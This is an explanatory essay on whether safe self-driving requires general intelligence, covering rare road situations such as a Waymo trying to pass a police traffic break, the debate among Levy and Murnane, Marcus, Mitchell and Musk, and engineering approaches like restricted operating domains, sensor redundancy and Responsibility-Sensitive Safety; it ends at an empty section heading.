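# Does Safe Self-Driving Require General Intelligence?

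## Rare situations on the road and what "requires general intelligence" could mean

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the driving, using cameras, radar and other sensors, and often a detailed map. Google engineers began one of the best-known projects in 2009. It became the company Waymo, which opened a paid taxi service in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel in 2020, according to The Michigan Engineer's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses "prescience and patience"*. Waymo now sells about 500,000 rides a week in these driverless taxis, or robotaxis, in American cities, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports.

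Most driving is routine. The long-running dispute is about situations so odd or rare that nobody prepared the software for them. Some researchers think handling these safely requires general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and reason across the full range of tasks people can do. Others think careful engineering is enough.

### A traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November 2026 the California Highway Patrol held back northbound traffic on Interstate 280, near San Francisco, to clear debris from the road. In this routine procedure, called a traffic break, patrol cars slow the traffic and keep it behind them until the hazard is gone. A driverless Waymo reached the stopped line and tried to get around it. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the car edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, the officers closed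 the gap, and the car returned to its lane.

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-part account of awareness, in which a driver perceives what is there, comprehends what it means, and projects what will happen next before making a decision. On Interstate 280, perceiving the stopped cars, patrol cars and stretch of open road was probably the easy part. To comprehend the scene, the car had to recognize that the officers had deliberately blocked the lanes to keep the road beyond empty, and that their order covered every vehicle although no sign or signal gave it. To project what would happen next, it had to expect debris ahead, perhaps people on foot, and a short wait. The decision is trivial for a driver who has understood all this.

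Perception alone can't determine whether a car should drive into an open gap. Ullrich and colleagues compare two scenes in which a car's sensors would detect much the same strip of open road. In one, the strip runs past a queue on a highway, and the car can use it. In the other, a school has just let out, a bus is waiting on the left, and children may step out from between the parked cars on the right. The date matters too, because the children won't be there on a holiday. The researchers judge that people are still better than software at putting such details together, and that current driving systems are most limited in comprehension.

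### Edge cases and the long tail

An edge case is one rare situation of this sort. The long tail is the full set of edge cases. Each is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they are common enough to matter for safety. The name comes from the shape of a graph that ranks situations by how often they occur, with a few common ones at the left and a long, low line of rare ones extending to the right.

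The long tail is awkward because a car can meet rare situations fairly often even though most kinds never appear in a company's recorded driving. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation and each occurs, on average, once in 100 million miles. A car will then meet one of them about every 10,000 miles, which is less than many people drive in a year. Yet a company with ten million miles of recorded driving will have no example of roughly nine kinds in ten. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman makes the same point with a lottery. The results of a million tickets probably include no grand prize, although that is the outcome people care about most. Severe crashes may likewise be missing from a large sample of driving, although they are the outcomes people most want to avoid.

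An edge case can consist entirely of ordinary things. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any decent set of training data includes people, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on how they relate to each other in the scene.

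A familiar problem can also become an edge case when it occurs in many places at once. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025 they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that way. But the cars sometimes request a confirmation check first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that these requests piled up with so many lights out, and that the delays added to the congestion.

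People disagree about what counts as an edge case. Koopman includes anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the street. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Star that some of these events are edge cases for autonomous vehicles but not necessarily for transportation, since a big city has a marathon or a festival on many weekends. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, objected to the term more sharply in a July 2026 letter to developers, insisting that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme". Both objections are fair, and they fit the definition above if rarity is measured per mile driven. The Highway Patrol runs traffic breaks routinely, but few miles of driving include one, so software that learns from those miles will have few examples.

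### Who is driving, and where

Much confusion about self-driving cars comes from treating very different products as one. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale, which has six levels. Level 0 is no automation, and Level 1 is help with one part of driving, such as keeping a set distance from the car in front. These levels matter for the argument:

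| Level | What the software does | What the person in the car does | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, ready to take over at any time | Depends on the product; a freeway traffic jam, for example |
| 3 | All of the driving | Takes over when the system asks | Within set limits |
| 4 | All of the driving, even if nobody answers a request for help | Nothing | Within set limits |
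| 5 | All of the driving | Nothing | Anywhere a competent person could drive |

A Level 2 car assists a driver who must supervise it. When its software misreads a traffic break, the driver brakes, so a good safety record reflects both the driver and the software. A robotaxi is a Level 4 vehicle and has no driver to do this. It must be able to slow or stop when it can't continue safely (a safe stop), and companies also employ remote staff who answer queries from the car's software or suggest a path (remote assistance). Product labels have not made this difference clear. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of the field, found that most systems advertised as "autonomous" at the time were Level 2 or Level 3.

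A Level 4 car's operating domain (formally, its operational design domain) is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which its makers designed it to drive. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, lists geography, traffic, speed and type of roadway among the possible limits on this domain. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles must approve the domain. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, a filing with another state regulator, records that the department expanded Waymo's domain in November 2025 to include San Diego and Sacramento, among other places.

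A year later, on 11 November 2026, the department barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, citing the traffic break and several cars that had driven into a closed construction zone, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Before that, the company had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

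So a company or a regulator can deal with a hard class of situations by excluding it from the conditions in which the car is allowed to drive. This is very effective for some situations, but others can't be excluded in advance. On 4 July 2026, in San Francisco, a man ran into the road, put a firework down and lit it, and a Waymo drove forward over it as it exploded. No list of permitted streets and speeds would have excluded that situation.

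### Common sense is less than general intelligence

The claim that driving "needs general intelligence" is much stronger than the claim that cars "lack common sense", though the two may sound alike.

Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as the ability to use ordinary knowledge from experience effectively to reach ordinary, practical goals. They stress the use, since someone can know many facts and still fail to recall the right one when it matters. In their account, much of daily life is routine, such as an uneventful drive to work, and takes little thought. When something unusual interrupts the routine, people first use common sense to find a quick, plausible explanation and a next step, and they turn to slower analysis only if that fails. The traffic break is such an interruption. To handle it, a driver needs to know that police block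 roads for a reason and that the reason usually passes, but doesn't need algebra or the ability to learn a new trade.

General intelligence also covers the algebra and the new trade. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) ranks systems by generalization, their ability to handle situations that differ from those they have met before. A program with local generalization copes with new examples of a familiar kind, such as photographs of cats it hasn't seen. Broad generalization covers a whole field of activity, including situations the designers could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a Level 5 car and a household robot that can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Chollet reserves the term "general intelligence" for the highest level, extreme generalization, which is the ability to take on entirely new tasks in unfamiliar fields.

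On this ladder, a car could drive everywhere and still fall short of general intelligence. But that follows from the ladder's definitions. In practice, it may be impossible to build a machine that can handle everything on the road but not much else. Common sense about police officers, for example, is partly common sense about people, and it is hard to say where the knowledge a driver needs ends.

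Chollet also warns against inferring general intelligence from a machine's skill as we would from a person's. A person must use general intelligence to learn to play chess well, but a chess program can play equally well without having it, because its programmers supplied the intelligence. Similarly, even if people rely on broad understanding to drive, a self-driving car might not have to.

### Three readings of the claim

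"Safe self-driving requires general intelligence" can mean at least three things, depending on what "safe" covers and where the car has to go.

- Reading one: a car needs general intelligence to crash less than people do inside a restricted operating domain. This is a claim about rates. The people in the comparison include the tired, the drunk and the distracted, and a car can make bizarre mistakes and still beat them so long as those mistakes seldom lead to a crash.
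- Reading two: a car needs general intelligence to drive anywhere a person can. This is the claim about Level 5, where nobody can drop a difficult road from the list. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* comes close to it in describing a sufficiently developed "general AI system" as the distinctive challenge of Level 5. Chollet puts the same car one rung lower.
- Reading three: a car needs general intelligence to avoid failures that no competent person would make. Here the kind of mistake matters more than the total, and a mistake counts even when luck or a quick police officer prevents any harm.

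These are all claims that safe driving requires general intelligence, so a single car that drives safely without it would refute them. Failures by today's cars cannot prove them, however many there are, because a failing car may simply lack a sensor, a rule or a few thousand more examples. But Koopman describes current robotaxi services as a hybrid of computer and human driver. If remote staff supply the understanding in the hard moments, a good safety record is not entirely that of a machine without general intelligence.

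Sataua relays Waymo's report that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. If that figure holds up and remote helpers don't account for it, reading one is false, at least for the places where Waymo drives, since nobody thinks its cars could learn a new trade. The traffic break on Interstate 280 doesn't change this, because Waymo says the recent freeway incidents involved no collisions or injuries, so they don't add to the crash count.

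The same evening looks quite different under reading three. The human drivers in the front row waited behind the patrol cars, while the Waymo tried to get past them. California's regulator cited that attempt when it called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard", even though it had no crash to cite. The incident shows that this software lacked something a competent driver has, but it doesn't settle reading three. Engineers might fix this with a rule about patrol cars or more recordings of traffic breaks, but it's unclear whether such fixes can ever catch up with the supply of new situations. The crash figures and the traffic break provide little evidence about reading two, because all of those miles come from cities and roads that Waymo picked.

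### Four positions

There are four broad positions on how to deal with the long tail of rare situations, and a company can act on more than one at once. The first is that safe driving needs general understanding, because new situations never run out and a driver can handle an unforeseen one only by understanding objects, people and purposes. The second, held by many engineers, is that narrow methods suffice: good sensors, a great deal of data, thorough testing, a restricted operating domain and a safe stop for whatever is left over. The third, a newer proposal, is to borrow general knowledge from vision-language models, which have learned from huge collections of images and text and can describe a scene and reason about it in words. The fourth is to adapt the road as well as the car, so that a work crew or patrol car would announce a closure in a form that software can read and the self-driving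 car would no longer have to guess what the officers meant.

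## The case that safe driving needs general understanding

The claim that driving takes general understanding is older than the robotaxi, and it has shrunk over the years as engineers solved problems that its supporters had put out of reach. The supporters seldom set it out step by step, but most of what they say fits one argument:

1. Rare situations on the road never run out.
2. Nobody can list them all in advance or collect training examples of every kind.
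3. People cope with a situation they have never met by understanding it.
4. So a car that drives safely must understand such situations too.

The debate over the second premise goes back at least to 2004, when it concerned an ordinary piece of driving.

### Rules that nobody can write down

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, a book about which jobs computers would take over. They expected people to keep tasks such as turning left across oncoming traffic. They wrote that so many factors affect the turn that it is "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind a driver's behaviour.

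Levy and Murnane (2005) argued in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* that a computer can replace a person at a task if the information comes in a form it can process and somebody can express the processing as rules. They counted statistical models and neural networks trained on past examples as rules, including the software that mortgage brokers use to estimate whether a borrower will default. The left turn seemed to meet neither condition. A driver combines sights and sounds from the street with the feel of the brake pedal and the steering wheel, and can't explain how. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell."

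Later events weakened the left-turn example. *The Future of Employment*, a later study of computers and jobs, contrasts it with Google's announcement in October 2010 that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Drivers still can't state the rules they follow when turning left, but engineers could write their own rules and leave much of the rest to networks trained on examples.

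Levy and Murnane also observed in the 2005 paper that most software solves only the problems its programmers foresaw, a point that has lasted better. They describe a technician trying to repair the power seat in a new Ford Taurus. The technician's diagnostic tool checks for the faults that the factory's engineers expected, such as a bad switch or a broken wire. If the cause is an unforeseen interaction between the car's electronic parts, the tool finds nothing, and the technician has to work it out, perhaps by analogy with an earlier repair. Driving software is in the same position as the diagnostic tool when it meets an edge case.

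In *Dancing with Robots*, Levy and Murnane (2013) based their argument about driving on cases like a softball rolling into the street ten feet in front of a car, which replaced their earlier example of a left turn. A laser-based collision system detects a harmless object three and a half inches across. An experienced driver brakes because they remember, without any cue in the scene beyond the ball, that a child may be running after it. Levy and Murnane attributed Google's progress to simplifying the task, since its test cars had hand-edited maps of a limited number of roads and a human driver to deal with emergencies.

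The softball is a slightly awkward example, though, because a programmer who thinks of it can write a rule for it. *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021), a design for driving software based on logical rules, takes this approach and reports that common sense about driving can be modelled "with relative ease". For instance, if the system misreads a 35 sign as 85, it can reject the reading because 85 is too fast for a city. The demonstrations included a lane change in heavy city traffic and a right turn that had to wait for pedestrians, and the researchers left more nuanced reasoning for later. The work shows that people can write down particular pieces of common sense, but two routine manoeuvres can't settle whether anyone can write down enough of them, which is what Premise 2 is about.

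### Why more examples may not be enough

A company that can't write the rules can still record a great deal of driving and train software on it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized this approach in a 2016 interview, arguing that a learned system does well only to the extent that situations resemble its training data. It would therefore be terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto and worse wherever something uncommon turned up. At a parade, for example, a person with little experience of parades sees a lot of people and decides to stop and wait a while. A car might misinterpret the crowd because it doesn't look like the individual pedestrians in the training data.

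Marcus reprinted the interview in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* in August 2023, just after California regulators allowed Waymo and its then rival Cruise to operate around the clock throughout San Francisco. He thought nearly every word still applied, since "there's no way to list" all the odd things that can happen in the real world. Within a week of the decision, a driverless car got stuck in concrete. He also cited ten cars that stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre, but that is weaker evidence, because a lost connection has little to do with how well the software can interpret a scene.

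Marcus acknowledged that snow and rain had become less of a problem since 2016. This matters because bad weather had been one of his main examples, and engineers had made progress on it without giving the cars common sense. His argument depends on there always being other situations that cars can't handle without it.

One reason safe driving might need general understanding is that people will create new situations on purpose. In *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, kraemahz (2022) asks whether driving anywhere without supervision would take artificial general intelligence (AGI). The post suggests that people might box a driverless car in, throw paint at its cameras, or pose as road workers in order to rob it. A commenter added that criminals would probably invent new tricks once such cars were common, such as blocking a road with cardboard figures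 that the software would take for people. If that is right, even a complete list of today's edge cases would go out of date, partly because the cars themselves would prompt new tricks.

In a book extract published by Nautilus, *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), the computer scientist Hector Levesque makes a more abstract case against relying on examples. He describes an "engineering strategy" that handles the most common cases first, then less common ones, and stops at perhaps 99.9 per cent. The strategy works for bridges and rockets but can fail badly when the remaining cases, though rare, are enormous.

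To show how, Levesque imagines a trillion numbers with an average of 100,000. Nearly all of them are tiny, but a thousand are around 100 trillion each, and these account for almost the whole average. Someone who doesn't know this estimates the average by drawing numbers at random. The estimate is 100 after ten draws, about 1,000 after a thousand, and about 10,000 after a million. It is still about 10,000 after a billion. Stopping there seems reasonable, but the estimate is only a tenth of the true average because none of the giant numbers has come up.

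He then supposes that each number is the death toll for one simulated year of using a new technology. The technology is meant to fight a problem that kills 36,000 people a year, the number of US traffic deaths in 2012. Its true average is nearly three times worse than doing nothing, but it looks well worth having because most simulated years have fewer than 100 deaths and the average after a billion years is 10,000.

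This challenges even the modest goal of crashing less than people do, because it casts doubt on the use of averages. But the argument works only if the rare events do enormous harm, and a single car crash seldom kills more than a few people. A long tail of driving situations doesn't imply a long tail of death tolls. The worry is more serious for a fleet, where many cars run the same software and can make the same mistake on the same day. The San Francisco power cut was a mild example.

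Engineers who build driving software also accept much of premise 2. *Patronus*, a design published in November 2026, says that the cases that remain hard are rare and ambiguous, such as a worker waving traffic through a red light. It also says that imitation makes things worse, because software that has learned by copying recorded drivers can drift into situations the recordings never covered. Its errors there lead to even less familiar situations, so they compound.

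### How people cope with the unfamiliar

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has done the most to explain premise 3. Her essay on it ran first in the magazine Aeon and then in The Next Web as *Snowmen can't walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021). She asks the reader to imagine rounding a bend and seeing something in the road. A driver will go over a torn paper bag but swerve around broken glass. They will stop for a dog but drive on toward a flock of pigeons, because the pigeons will fly away. They might drive through a heap of snow but steer around a snowman. The right action depends on what the thing is and what it will do next, and people usually know both without thinking.

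Self-driving cars of the time tended to brake hard for obstacles that no person would stop for. Mitchell reported that their most common accident was being rear-ended by a human driver. She doubted that more training data or explicit rules would solve such problems, and expected the lack of common sense to be the main barrier to the wide use of fully autonomous cars.

In Mitchell's account, common sense rests on "core knowledge" that babies either have at birth or pick up very early. By five months they know that an object still exists when something hides it, and by 18 months they can tell when another person needs help. Adults are mostly unaware of knowing such things, which makes this knowledge hard to write down. Polanyi's point about the skill of turning a wheel thus also applies to what a driver knows about the world. Mitchell suspected that there was no shortcut to this knowledge and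 that machines might have to learn more as children do.

That part of the essay now needs some qualification, because vision-language models have since acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from text and images, without anything like a childhood. It is less clear how reliably they can use that knowledge while driving.

Mitchell calls the wider problem the "barrier of meaning", a phrase from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota. In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, Mitchell (2020) reports on a workshop where thirty researchers discussed what understanding consists of. Besides core knowledge, they listed causal models and the ability to apply an idea to a new situation by analogy. They also included knowing when one needs more information and where to get it, which is useful to a driver facing a line of stopped patrol cars.

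The workshop didn't define understanding, and Mitchell says the term is ill-defined. One participant thought that anyone who believes understanding is a single general process should show this with data on human minds and brains. If understanding is instead a set of separate abilities, a car may need only some of them, and engineers may be able to supply those one at a time.

Mitchell also offered an explanation for why so many people expected driverless cars too soon. Her paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) cites forecasts such as a 2015 Guardian headline predicting that readers would always ride in the back seat from 2020. In a talk of the same name, summarized in the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she warned against assuming that whatever feels easy to people is easy in itself. A driver can tell a snowman from a heap of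 snow without effort, so people may underestimate how hard it is to program a car to do the same.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion on their own, because a car might handle strange situations without understanding them, just as Chollet's chess program plays chess without understanding it. The car might slow down, stop, or ask a remote worker for help. Supporters of the argument have to show that these substitutes fail often enough to make the car unsafe. Mitchell's braking example helps them, since a car that stops for a harmless object can cause a crash.

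### Musk and Marcus draw opposite conclusions

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, came to the same conclusion after predicting more than a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020. In July 2021, with another software release late, he wrote that self-driving in general "requires solving a large part of real-world AI", according to Futurism's *Elon Musk Says He's Surprised to Discover That Self-Driving Cars Are Difficult*. He admitted that he hadn't expected it to be so hard, though he now found the difficulty obvious.

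Elon Musk's argument was more about roads than rare events. In Fox Business' *Tesla's Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*, he said that people built the road system for eyes and brains, so a car that drives unsupervised needs good cameras and a neural network that can do what a driver's brain does. He added that Tesla was developing "probably the most advanced real-world AI in the world".

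Musk and Marcus agree that driving everywhere takes something much more general than lane-keeping software. Musk concludes that Tesla is building that more general AI by working on driving. One commenter on the LessWrong post recalled him saying that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would run on basically the same AI as its cars. Marcus concludes that nobody has the necessary technology yet, so cars that can drive anywhere are far off and researchers should look for new methods. They disagree about whether training networks on more and more driving will eventually produce understanding. Mitchell warned in the talk that progress in one narrow field is not necessarily progress towards general intelligence, and that warning applies to Musk's argument.

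Neither man's forecast has proved entirely right. In February 2026, DSHR's Blog (2026) described two layers of human supervision in the service that Tesla markets as "Robotaxi", with drivers in the cars and remote operators as backup. Waymo has meanwhile disputed the idea that better AI can make up for fewer sensors. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), visibility in Waymo's tests was far better when cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) worked together. This matters because a car must detect a child before it can understand what the child is doing. Axios notes that Waymo has an interest in saying this, because strict safety standards would favour the company with the longest record of testing.

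Marcus has changed his position more than he acknowledges. In 2023 he wrote that "we don't actually have any truly self-driving cars yet", arguing that every one had a person on board or watching remotely. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he assumed that truly driverless cars existed and predicted only that they would remain in a modest number of cities, mostly in good weather. The part about cities has held up reasonably well. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct and ruled out AGI in 2026 or 2027.

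Gary Marcus's forecasts for 2029, listed on the prediction market Manifold as *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, go further. He expects driverless taxi rides to become common, though available in fewer than half of the world's cities of at least 100,000 people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another long-standing sceptic, has made a similar adjustment and now counts services with remote human help towards his own forecast for driverless taxis.

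The newest versions of the claim concede more. Raichelgauz, in the 2026 opinion piece *Autonomous cars need common sense*, accepts that self-driving cars outperform people in many situations and gives Waymo enormous credit, but complains that the cars still fail in ways no human would. Ullrich and colleagues make a milder claim, suggesting that highly automated cars may need some AI that generalizes, especially for edge cases. They would keep the narrow subsystems that already work well, partly because engineers can explain and debug them more easily.

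The table matches each statement to the premise it mainly supports and to the three readings of "safe driving requires general intelligence", in which safe driving means (1) crashing less than people do in a restricted area, (2) driving anywhere, or (3) avoiding mistakes that no competent person would make.

| Author | Date | Main premise | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and Murnane | 2004–05 | 2, for rules | One and two, since even ordinary traffic seemed out of reach |
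| Levy and Murnane | 2013 | 2 and 3 | Two, since maps and a short list of roads simplify the task |
| Levesque | 2017 | 2, for examples | One, but only if the rare events are disastrous enough |
| Mitchell | 2020–21 | 3 | Two and three |
| Musk | 2021 | The conclusion | Two, since he is talking about "generalized" driving |
| Marcus | 2016–23 | 1 and 2 | Mainly two, with some examples that fit three |
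| Raichelgauz | 2026 | The conclusion | Three |

Only the arguments in the first and third rows count against a robotaxi that outperforms human drivers on its home streets. Experience has made the first outdated, and the third relies on an assumption about the size of disasters that doesn't fit single cars well. Most of the case for general understanding therefore concerns the second and third readings.

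### Decisions that take a few seconds

In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter called ChristianKl objected that a car has to make only the kinds of decision that people make in a few seconds, so it doesn't need many of the abilities an AGI would have. This is partly right, since drivers don't have to prove theorems or plan careers, and a machine that can't do these things might still be an excellent driver.

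But a quick decision can draw on a lot of knowledge. Braking for the softball takes a moment, but it depends on knowing something about children. ChristianKl gave a better example in the same discussion, from a woman who grew up in Karachi. Drivers there who are waiting at a red light on a quiet road start moving if a motorcycle tries to pull up beside them, because the rider may be a mugger. That decision takes perhaps two seconds and requires some knowledge of robbery, motorcycles and Karachi. ChristianKl also mentioned Musk's experience as a reason for doubt, since Tesla had found that its software needed to be much more general than it first expected.

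Another commenter, quanticle, questioned premise 3, arguing that people don't handle many of these situations especially well either, and that it isn't obvious what anyone should do about a person who stands in front of the car just to delay it. Quanticle's remedy is to build into the car the unwritten rules that drivers follow, which differ from the written ones.

That would work for Karachi once an engineer had heard of the custom, and the software would then pull away from motorcycles at red lights. A local driver also knows why the custom exists, so they would stay put if the rider turned out to be a police officer.

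## The case that engineering and restricted operating areas are enough

Engineers at Waymo and at Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers, largely accept that nobody can list every rare situation a car might meet, but they don't think a safe car has to understand each one. In the strongest form of their view, a car can avoid most odd situations by staying away from the places where they occur. In the rest, it only has to notice that something is wrong and stop safely until the problem passes or somebody helps.

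Noticing that something is wrong usually takes less knowledge than working out what it is. Marcus's parade example illustrates this, although he used it to argue the opposite. A car with a rule against driving into crowds could stop and wait without knowing what a parade is.

This view accepts that the car will sometimes fail. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, set two requirements: the car must go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and it must eliminate "unreasonable risk", with the company stating openly where it draws the line. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond" / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* gives a baby lying on the road as an example of an unreasonable risk and two tyres going flat at once as an example of a reasonable one. The second requirement would rule out some failures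 that no competent person would make, but Mobileye itself proposes the list of those failures.

### Choosing where the car drives

Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said in a March 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint that the company builds and evaluates its software for an operating domain, defined by factors such as freeways, snow, fog and density, and then checks whether a city fits. Waymo's first commercial service, in 2020, kept mostly to Chandler, Arizona, which he called a place of low to medium complexity. The company took on the hardest parts of San Francisco only with its next generation of cars, after collecting data across the United States.

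Engineers can also split an operating domain into many small ones, each with its own limits, and have the car switch between them as conditions change, as Koopman, Osyk and Weast propose in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). On a dry, flat highway, the car could follow others fairly closely. Before a bridge in near-freezing weather, it would slow down even if it detected no ice, and after a World Cup match, it would expect people to step out near the stadium.

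In one of their examples, a ball rolling into the street makes the car switch to a very low speed because a child may follow. This is the same situation as Levy and Murnane's softball example, and the car can handle it without knowing anything about children, though somebody still has to think of the ball in advance. For situations nobody has thought of, the proposal relies on caution. A company could begin by keeping its cars below 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions, then raise the limit for each condition after testing it.

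### Maps and overlapping sensors

Waymo gives its cars detailed maps of the streets they drive on. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the map serves as a kind of memory, so the car can use its computing power for whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. A map can also show where lanes merge, who has priority and where a pedestrian might be out of sight. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) points out that a car with this information can slow down gently in advance.

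The sensors overlap because each kind fails in different conditions. Cameras can read signs but struggle in the dark or when facing the sun. Lidar works in the dark and measures shapes precisely, while radar works best in fog and heavy rain. Dolgov described a Waymo that was edging round a stopped bus when it detected a pedestrian on the far side. Some laser pulses had bounced under the bus and picked up the movement of the person's feet, and this faint signal was enough for the software to slow the car and give the person more room.

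Waymo and Mobileye disagree about how to combine sensors. Waymo's software combines data from all its sensors into one picture of the scene. Mobileye objects in *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) that a car built this way still depends on a single picture. Mobileye builds one picture from cameras and another from radar and lidar, and it ran separate test fleets to show that each could work alone. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared this to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same time.

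### Compound systems and end-to-end models

An end-to-end model is a single learned network that turns sensor data into driving actions. A compound system consists of separate learned and hand-designed parts that check one another. At a stop sign, for example, one part might detect the sign, another might propose a path, and a hand-written rule might reject any path that crosses the line without a full stop. If the car runs the sign, engineers can find out which part failed.

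An end-to-end model has no such rule unless someone adds one. It learns by predicting what a human driver would do, and most drivers slow down at a stop sign without quite stopping. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, say that such training leads a model to choose the "common & incorrect" action over the "rare & correct" one. More recordings of ordinary drivers wouldn't fix this, since they would contain more rolling stops.

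In practice the two designs overlap. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes General Motors' version, in which engineers train a shared network end to end but also make it output objects and maps that people can inspect. Separate guardrails then check the path for collisions and safety margins. Dolgov said that Waymo's software was end-to-end, with a good deal of added structure. That structure includes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

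Mobileye argues mathematically for using parts that check one another. For example, a primary system predicts where the lane is, and a guardian system checks whether the prediction is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the prediction of a third system, the fallback. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three fail together. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent. Each pair then fails together once in a million cases. There are three pairs, so the combined system fails at most about three times in a million.

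### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye also uses a set of formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) because they thought test driving alone could never show that a car was safe enough. They estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing that a car was a thousand times safer would take roughly 30 billion miles of test driving, and the company would have to start again whenever it changed the planning software.

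RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Keep far enough back to avoid hitting the car in front.
2. Don't cut in without leaving enough room.
3. Don't insist on the right of way if someone else fails to yield.
4. Take care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another, even if it means crossing a lane line.

The formula for the first rule gives the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

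$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the time the rear car takes to respond. The other values describe the worst case. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ while responding, then brake at only $b_r$, the minimum it can be relied on to achieve, while the front car brakes at $b_f$, the maximum expected of it. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

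Koopman and colleagues calculate the safe gap between two cars both travelling at 25 metres per second, or about 56 mph. The rear car responds after half a second and may accelerate at 0.3 g until then, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it then brakes at 0.6 g and the front car brakes at 1 g, the safe gap is 12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 − 31.9, or about 40.5 metres. The two-second rule that drivers learn would give 50 metres.

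If the gap is smaller than this, the car must brake until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. This rule provably prevents rear-end crashes. When the gap first becomes too small, the rear car still has just enough room to respond and brake, because the formula allowed for both. The same argument applies each time the gap shrinks.

The proof holds only if its assumptions do. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, the safe gap in the example grows to about 695 metres, which is too long for an ordinary road. A company that assumes ice everywhere will therefore have a useless car, but assuming good grip risks leaving too small a gap. Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded while it owned Mobileye, also found that the original formula can miss a crash in which a fast rear car with better brakes hits the front car while both are still moving, because it compares only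 where the two cars come to rest. They added a term to cover this case.

RSS is meant to guarantee that a car following its rules never causes a crash, though other drivers can still hit it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an academic introduction, explains that RSS is more a way to break safety down into checkable conditions than a method of driving. This makes it useful alongside learned software, which is hard to check directly. But a car can't work out what a police officer wants from rules about distance and priority. It could, for example, keep every required gap while edging round a line of patrol cars.

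### Stopping instead of understanding

A car that detects a problem needs something safe to do next. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW handles this in its Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system. The car normally follows a comfortable path based on all its sensors. It also calculates safety limits from each sensor separately, and if it is breaking two or more of them, it switches to a simple fallback path. Requiring two makes a single faulty sensor less likely to cause a needless emergency stop.

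*SafetyNet* (2021) tested a learned planner in simulation with a rule-based fallback layer, which replaced any path that left the road, came too close to another road user or required impossible steering. Collisions fell by 95 per cent and close calls by 40 per cent. The layer did not model why people act as they do, so this is good evidence that simple checks can prevent many crashes. However, overly passive driving rose by 29.5 per cent.

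### Simulation and staged release

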